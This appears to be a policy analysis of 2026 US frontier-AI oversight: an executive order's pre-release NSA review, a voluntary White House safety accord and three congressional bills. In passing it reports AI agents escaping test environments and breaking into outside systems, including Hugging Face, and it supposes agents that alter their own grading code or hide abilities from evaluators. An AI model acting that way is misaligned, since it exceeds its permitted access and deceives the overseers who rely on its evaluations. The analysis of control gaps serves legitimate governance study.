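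People with very different politics reached the same conclusion as Conner. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) saw the treatment of GPT-5.6 as the sign that Anthropic was not a special case. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

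There are good legal reasons to doubt the label. Just Security, another legal website, argues that the president could not have created mandatory licensing by this order, since that requires authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The argument is persuasive for a formal permit system, but the government didn't use one. It restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, which Congress had already authorised for other purposes. OpenAI agreed to a government request, which left it with no order to challenge in court.

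A different objection is that the framework can't have caused either delay, because it did not exist until 31 July. The events of June and July showed that the government could keep a model off the market, and that at least one company took a request seriously soon after seeing what had happened to a competitor. This supports Conner's claim that participation is "voluntary" in name only. It is weaker evidence of how reviews have worked since August, and because the rules are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether a later launch date was the company's choice.

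What happened to GPT-5.6 can fairly be called "licensing in practice", but the arrangement gives companies less procedural protection than an ordinary licence would, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by some date and appeal against a refusal. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Conner proposes that Congress grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Otherwise, Conner warns, an administration could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election.

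### One agency as standard-setter and judge

Even if everyone took part willingly, the test might be wrong. Section 3(a) requires the agencies to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model, then provides that the director of the NSA shall make "such a determination". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as making the NSA's director responsible for both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. No outside expert would be able to catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed a new style of attack, for example, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and the test's own designers would certify it as not covered.

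The Federation proposes putting an independent assessor between the developer and the agencies. It suggests federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include centers run by MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. These centers already have secure facilities and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. The government would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or bank could see whether it qualifies.

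These centers would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check. They already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the Federation counts this as an advantage. But an assessor might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark is poor. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a second group of experts would at least see the test. It would not widen the test beyond hacking, and the Federation aims to preserve the order's original goals.

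### A model that never leaves the company

Legal reach is the order's weakest point. It gives no agency power over training or internal deployment, and section 3(c) rules out interpreting it to grant such power. The government's access is tied to a release and begins at most 30 days beforehand. If a company finished a model on 1 January, immediately used it for AI research, and planned to give it to trusted partners on 1 June, the government could first examine it in early May, after four months of internal use. If the company kept the model to itself, the 30-day period would never begin.

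The secret benchmark might still pick out such a model if the government got to test it. Hacking and AI research both rely heavily on programming, so a model that is excellent at one will often be good at the other. Mythos's hacking ability prompted the order, for example, and Anthropic's researchers also reported large gains from it. But a developer could build a model for research and train it to refuse hacking tasks, or release a restricted version and keep the stronger one for its own staff. Testing the released version would then reveal little about the model doing the research.

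The order does let developers approach the government about models still under development, so a company could volunteer an internal model months before any release. But Axios reports that at the August briefing, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. That timing makes sense for checking a product, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, but it is too late for detecting self-improvement. Even if the NSA designated an internal model, the designation would have no effect until the company wanted to release it.

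Reviewers would learn about a single model but little about the company. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The answers would not show what share of the company's research AI performs, or how quickly each model is improving on the last. The order also does not require companies to report incidents. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and no pre-release review would have covered that evaluation. After a series of such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary company reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting and more insight into internal deployments.

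The government's technical capacity is stronger, at least for the job the order sets. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and CAISI has tested frontier models for several companies. Measuring how much AI speeds up research takes other skills, but the benchmark could be a start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need a government test that can tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The agencies could add tests of AI research ability to the benchmark. If they applied these tests to every large model, including internal ones, they would gradually accumulate the kind of dated scores that METR had to get from Anthropic.

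The export controls of June 2026 show that the government can intervene within days, but they took a product away from customers. Executive Order 14409 provides no way to halt a training run or internal use.

The process could make internal use more attractive. A company that releases a powerful model now faces a secret test, up to a month of government access and a possible delay with no published rules, all of which it avoids by keeping the model for its own research. Most developers need revenue and will keep releasing models, but one that expected large gains from automated research would have another reason to postpone release.

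## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Executive Order 14409 lets the government examine some models shortly before release. The administration's next step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, applies earlier in a model's development but relies on the companies to check themselves. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, which is all the term means here. Five days later, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

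### What the six companies signed

The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a document of two pages, one of them for signatures. It asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

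1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as the developer intends. They also have to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

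The first layer applies "during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord therefore covers development as well as release, unlike the executive order. It is less clear whether the accord covers a finished model that only the company's own staff use, because "deployment" can mean internal use or release to customers.

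It names the risks of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but the list is open because it begins with "areas like". The clause about hacking reflects the events of the summer. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

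The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. A company could adopt a weak test for dangerous abilities, run it every month as planned, and pass the audit.

The accord is voluntary. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The text leaves room for a later law, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps", and the companies promise to carry them out either way (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

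The government had tried voluntary promises before. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The commitments were expected to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later Congress had not passed such a law. The new accord mainly adds structure around the tests, especially the board committee. However, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies already do some of what the accord includes or had previously promised to.

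### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the same year.

The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Only the last area could naturally include self-improvement.

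*Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a reporting system through which AI companies would warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. In the same week, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They attached no legal duty to this warning, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

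The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic model, still in testing, that had submitted visa applications. The case shows that the task force is willing to ask about systems that no customer has used. A reporting system that worked this way would supply the incident reports that the executive order does not require.

An industry self-regulatory organisation would be one way to make self-regulation more formal. American stockbrokers have FINRA, a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, supervises FINRA.

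AI companies have only the beginnings of a body like FINRA. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* describes membership as open to organisations that develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. Companies can choose not to join. To do what FINRA does, the Forum would need inspectors, penalties, oversight by a public agency and a law requiring developers to join.

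### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord contained no dates, but the companies and the task force agreed on some on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. The first two columns below follow the White House statement as described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

| Deadline | Commitment by each company | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can overrule managers |
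| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish, and who outside the company sees it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a first compliance review by independent directors | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

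The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. Faisal notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor.

Some of the commitments are firmer than others. Faisal applies "will aim" to all of them, but in the passages of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the phrase applies only to the board meeting, while the companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to the minimum standards. None of the commitments carries a penalty, so the difference mostly affects how embarrassing it would be for a company to miss a date.

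Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the auditor to check. METR's study of Anthropic took about eleven weeks, and an audit of that length starting on 1 January would end in mid-March. By then the board committees should have held their first reviews, and the task force's 120 days would be over. Unless a company already has an auditor at work, its directors will probably judge compliance in January from what its own staff tell them.

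### The arguments for and against self-regulation

Companies can act faster than Congress. Duball reports that lawmakers are at an impasse, and that Johnson considers the proposals in an earlier House report on AI "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Executive Order 14409 gives no agency the power to order a company to halt a rollout or to refrain from training a model.

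Companies also know their own systems best, because they have the internal models, the logs and the people who built them. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", Trump told reporters, adding that they are very complex. An outside auditor under contract can see much of what the company has without waiting for a law or a court order, as METR did at Anthropic. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including in safety.

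The argument from speed is good, at least as a reason to start now, but the argument from complexity is weaker. A few METR staff with no role in building Anthropic's models reached useful conclusions in under three months once the company gave them access. The difficulty Trump described is a reason to give outsiders more access and more time.

Trump expects enforcement to come from the companies "policing each other", because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. This could work for public accidents, since a scandal at one company may bring regulation on all of them. It works less well for what happens inside a laboratory, which competitors can't see. A company that automates its research faster also keeps the commercial benefit, while other people share the risk. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation, similarly argues that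 AI developers are in a race that drives unsafe decisions and that the American public bears the costs.

The accord's first two layers also depend on managers listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A safety team whose warnings are ignored could do everything the accord calls for and still change nothing. The board committee is meant for such cases and might help, but directors, like managers, answer to shareholders who want the company to win the AI race.

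The one legal sanction may be action by the FTC, which can pursue companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and never held one could face a case. To win, the FTC would have to show that the promise was misleading and that it mattered to customers. Duball noticed that Trump did not name the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

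Some signatories do not regard the accord as enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start".

### Who would audit the companies

Under the accord, the company chooses its own auditor. It presumably also pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing had this problem on a large scale. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited, and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors.

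The accord uses part of this design by having auditors report to an independent committee of the board. But the published commitments don't have that committee choose the auditor, and nobody inspects the auditors' work. Refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR was unpaid, but Anthropic still decided what METR could see and publish. The mandatory audits proposed in Congress, covered in the next section, raise the same question of who picks and supervises the auditor.

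The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, and whether there are enough of them depends on who qualifies. Large accounting and consulting firms employ many people who can check that a control exists and that staff follow it. Far fewer can tell whether a test would catch a model that hides its abilities, or whether a company's figures for AI research make sense.

METR's work gives a rough idea of how many such specialists would be needed. Sending a team the size of its Anthropic team to all six signatories at once would take 15 people, and they would answer only a single question. If cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the models' own behaviour each needed 15 people, the total would be 60. That isn't many for an established profession, but AI companies compete for the same people, and the signatories had only four weeks from the December meeting to hire their auditors.

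A shortage of qualified auditors would normally strengthen their position, because a company could not easily dismiss a strict firm if few others were qualified to replace it. But without required qualifications, a company can hire a less expert firm and still meet the deadline. Minimum requirements for auditors would therefore do more for their independence than an earlier hiring date, even if some companies had to wait for an auditor.

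### AI used to build AI

None of the published commitments limits how a company may use AI to build AI, or how fast that research may go. A company whose models went from leading a quarter of its research to leading nearly all of it would still comply fully, as long as the models used only the systems they had permission to use and raised no alarm about weapons or hacking. The hacking clause would apply if a research agent broke into a restricted cluster or secretly changed the code that grades it, because that is unintended access.

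The companies could extend the accord to cover automated AI research without signing a new one, because the phrase "areas like" leaves room to add to the list of monitored risks. The regular meetings on standards would be a natural place to do so. The controls already have to monitor capabilities during training, which is when a jump in research ability would first appear. The accord still gives the task force no legal authority over a company that declines.

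The auditor's findings go to the board. The published terms don't require companies to share them with the government or the public, although the signatories expect the accord to give the public confidence. Michael's reporting system would alert the government to breaches and hacks, but because it is built around incidents, it would miss a steady rise in the share of research done by AI. Using the Frontier Model Forum as a go-between may save time, but the task force also needs to hear directly from a company whose position differs from the others'.

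The companies have most of the technical capacity. The task force's leaders are senior officials with other large jobs, and they have asked outside advisers to assess the risks. As director of national intelligence, Clayton could call on the NSA and other intelligence agencies to investigate a breach. Those agencies could not measure the pace of AI research, because the accord gives the government no access to internal models.

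The accord gives no one the power to stop a model's training or use. A company that finds a fault must fix it, but it does not have to pause training or stop using the model internally in the meantime. The task force can criticise, and President Trump could again use export controls, as he did in June. He gave little sign of wanting to hold back development, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

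## Three bills in the US Congress

The White House accord carries no penalties, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, so binding federal rules for AI developers would have to come from Congress. By 5 December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Targeted News Service carried their release of the draft and, a day later, the announcement of the MONITOR Act by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July.

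All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and what a model has to satisfy, according to the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats, one Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
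| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standard |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halt orders | Government can refuse approval | Government can block dangerous models |
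| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### The July version of FRONTIER

FRONTIER started as part of a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published in draft in June. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, the two introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress on any subject. Obernolte sponsored the bill, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan.

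H.R. 9925 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, so a developer could not stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages. Bigger companies have more duties, and each tier keeps the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

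| Developer | Size over the past three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organisation for ongoing assessment |

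A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verification organisations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes these as private bodies with access to a company's unredacted records at any time. Under the White House accord, an auditor checks only whether controls work as the company intended. A verification organisation would also judge whether the controls are good enough. It would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if it missed inadequate protection in models it had verified. The Under Secretary would therefore supervise the auditors, who have no supervisor under the accord, although each developer would still pick its own auditor.

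The bill treats safeguards as good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If its expected benefits are $20 billion, its safeguards are acceptable. A company that hopes to automate its research can claim enormous benefits, and most of the people exposed to the risk get no share of them.

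In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for most other violations, and wilful violations would be crimes. A company just large enough to count as "very large" spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the higher fine would roughly double its costs.

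This is far more power over internal models than Executive Order 14409 gives anyone. The safety framework has to cover how the company decides to use a model internally, and an emergency order could halt a training run. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have required a report, because "loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident even in a test.

H.R. 9925 would nevertheless do little about self-improvement itself. The Secretary can act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control. A company could legally double its pace of research every few months if doing so posed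 no such risk. A developer must publish a report on each model when it offers the model to third parties, so a model used only by the developer's staff would never need one.

The compute threshold also has a drafting problem. The Under Secretary must consider better algorithms when reviewing it, but may only raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can soon train equally capable models with less compute than it specifies. The largest companies would still train some models above the threshold, but most of the duties might not apply to a smaller model specialised in AI research.

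The revised version keeps the verification organisations and still has no binding federal safety standards. In the largest known change, the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. In July Trahan had praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard", in a statement on Capitol Releases. The bill may have lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte, because of the change. Hashim and colleagues report that he is not formally on the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him.

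### The demand for binding standards

Between July and December many safety advocates stopped treating transparency as enough. On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate, in a letter that ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblower accounts, and called their requests a minimum:

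- The government, not the companies, should set mandatory safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine models before internal as well as external deployment.
- Federal law should be a floor that states may exceed.

H.R. 9925 did not meet the requests on standards or state law. On standards, it would have let each company choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, within minimum rules for the framework. The revised FRONTIER fixes only the state-law problem. SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, meets all three requests.

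Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that also starts from government standards. Under the framework, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and no covered model could go on sale until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Government and independent experts would keep testing it after that. The other principles concern disclosure, public-private partnerships, protections for children and workers, and international standards.

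Cantwell's framework lists "automated improvement" among the catastrophic risks that the standards must address, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. It also calls for heightened review of systems "capable of self-improvement that may bypass safety controls". A model that speeds up research while its safety controls keep working would not get this review, although the standards could still cover it as automated improvement. Cantwell has published principles rather than a bill, so nobody has yet had to settle this difference in scope. The audit is due before release, so the standards on development would have to cover a model's internal use.

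The industry has its own alternative, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers before *Politico* published it in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Four days after the draft was published, Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

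### Government evaluators, private verifiers and licences

Under SAFE, government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone inside or outside the company used them. Testing before internal use is the feature that matters most for self-improvement. If a company uses model A to build B and B to build C, but sells only C, the evaluators would test B before the company used it to build C. Under the July FRONTIER, the verification organisation could examine B at any time, but the bill's summary includes no requirement that it finish before the company uses B.

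In September, Schiff made a related suggestion in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The senator called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. Under MONITOR, verification organisations would do the testing, and a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

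A statutory licence would improve on the current framework under Executive Order 14409 if it came with published criteria and a right of appeal, which the framework lacks. But a licence that only required approval before release would, like the order, not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. It would have to apply to internal deployment as well.

The choice between public and private testers is partly a trade-off between independence and skilled staff. Government evaluators don't rely on developers for business, but CAISI is small and would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more. Private verifiers can offer higher salaries and use experts from several fields, but they depend on developers for work. H.R. 9925 would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on the verifiers' independence.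 Government evaluators also carry a political risk because they answer to a Commerce Secretary who could favour one company. SAFE's sponsors promise due process, and Maloy describes the evaluators as "an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

SAFE provides civil penalties for violations and would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whether or not the models are on the market. Hugging Face, for instance, could have sought damages from OpenAI over the July break-in, even though no customer had been using the agents that caused it. Liability gives companies a reason to contain their research agents, but not to slow down research that harms nobody outside the company. Compensation is also little help if the harm is too large for any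 company to pay for.

### The SAFE clauses on pacing and human oversight

SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on either "the rate of growth in capabilities" or "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues, who quote these clauses, conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

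The oversight clause is the strongest support for their reading. If CAISI required meaningful human oversight of AI research, a company that let its models do research with no people involved would break the rule, whatever level of oversight CAISI chose. This assumes that the clause covers research inside the company and not just the behaviour of finished products. Its placement beside the bounds on development suggests that it does.

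A ban on fully automated research would still be narrow, because it would prevent the last step of a self-improvement loop but not the acceleration before it. It would have changed nothing at Anthropic in July, when the company rated none of its work fully autonomous, even though METR estimates that Anthropic's models were by then improving about twice as fast as before.

How much further the clause could go depends on the word "meaningful". If a team's agents propose 1,000 changes to the company's code every day and a person has to spend 15 minutes on each, the team needs 250 hours of review a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. If a person only has to approve a weekly plan, one reviewer is enough. Under the stricter rule, CAISI would in effect limit the pace of research, because the company could go no faster than its reviewers. The looser rule would count a nearly closed loop as supervised.

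The clause on growth instead limits how fast capabilities grow, whether people or AI systems do the research. A company with fully automated but slow research would comply, while one that relied on people and many new chips might not. The clause therefore wouldn't ban automation, although it could restrain the kind of acceleration that METR measured. It would need a reliable measure of capability, a problem covered in the later section on rules written for self-improving AI.

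As quoted, the clause also lets companies "specify" the bounds themselves, while CAISI makes them do so and keep to them. A company could then choose a limit so loose that it never applied. The words omitted from the quotation after "specify" could give CAISI a say over the limit. If they don't, the clause needs to give CAISI that say, or the power to reject a bound that is too loose.

Limits on inputs would be easier to check, because chips and computing time leave records. The bill's phrase is broad enough to cover the compute used for training and experiments, and probably the labour of AI agents. CAISI could cap the number of agent workdays a company uses for research. A cap of zero would ban automated research even where people supervised it, which is more than Hashim and colleagues suggest. A court would be most likely to reject this reading of the bill. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022)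 the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic importance. SAFE clearly authorises bounds on inputs, but a company could argue that a bound is not a prohibition. If the sponsors want CAISI to be able to ban fully automated research, they would be safer writing that power into the bill.

All of these clauses allow CAISI to act but do not require it to. An administration that opposed limits could leave these powers unused for years, and no company would be in breach.

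A smaller bill would supply some of the information needed to set such limits. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models by themselves. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible. The bill is easier to pass because it would not restrict anyone.

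### Emergency powers now, everything else in 18 months

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with SAFE. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill at the end of June 2027, which would be quick, they would take effect at the end of December 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by then at more than 60%. At the current pace, as METR estimates it, Anthropic would make as much progress in 18 months as it used to make in three years.

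The delay also weakens the emergency power, which takes effect immediately, because the Secretary has to know that something is wrong before ordering a halt. If the evaluators' work were among the delayed measures, they would not yet be inside the companies to discover problems. The government would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, reports under the White House accord and whistleblowers. In June, the government was at least dealing with models that Anthropic had already announced.

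Even with good information, the emergency power suits sudden dangers better than gradual ones. Jacobs describes it as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An agent that has broken out of its test environment would qualify, but a research programme that gets 10% faster every month may never do so, because no month looks very different from the one before. The pacing clauses are the part of SAFE meant for gradual change, but the delay would apply to them unless the sponsors exempt them.

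The agency needs time to hire people, consult the public and write standards that a court will uphold, and a rushed standard might test for the wrong things. But H.R. 9925 proposed a schedule shorter than 18 months, giving the Under Secretary 180 days for the main rules and large developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. SAFE could also start in stages, with incident reports and data on automated research due within a few months, since companies like Anthropic already collect much of this information. This would give the agency better evidence for its standards.

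### One national law or fifty

The dispute over federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has done the most to shape these bills. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". He writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Obernolte and Trahan argued for one national framework in June in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of H.R. 9925, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a release from the Office of Congressman Obernolte.

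This argument is democratic as well as economic. A developer normally sells the same model in every state, so if a large state sets the strictest rule, it affects people across the country, including those who have no vote there. National security is also a federal responsibility, and most state governments have no one who can judge whether a model is good at building weapons.

Opponents reply that the proposed federal law is often weaker than what it replaces. J. B. Branch of Public Citizen said the June draft would take away the states' tools and defer to federal oversight that did not exist yet, as quoted in Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward*. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good because of its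 sweeping preemption.

H.R. 9925 partly addressed this. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas that the bill itself regulated: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could have kept laws that protect minors, laws of general application, and rules for deployers and users of AI. The bill's summary still named the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets.

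How much a patchwork of state laws burdens companies depends on whether the laws conflict or merely overlap. If one state requires a safety report within 15 days and another within 30, a company can send both the same report by day 15. The burden is heavier when one state forbids what another requires, or when each requires its own audit in its own format. Those problems are a good reason to harmonise the paperwork, but a poor reason to remove state safety duties in return for a federal law that has no binding standards or that mostly starts 18 months later. Congress could instead keep each state rule in force until the matching federal rule takes effect, which would protect companies from duplication without leaving a gap.

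All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Support extends beyond the left. Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, and Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling".

### Prospects after the November elections

None of these proposals is likely to pass in its present form this year. Congress's two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

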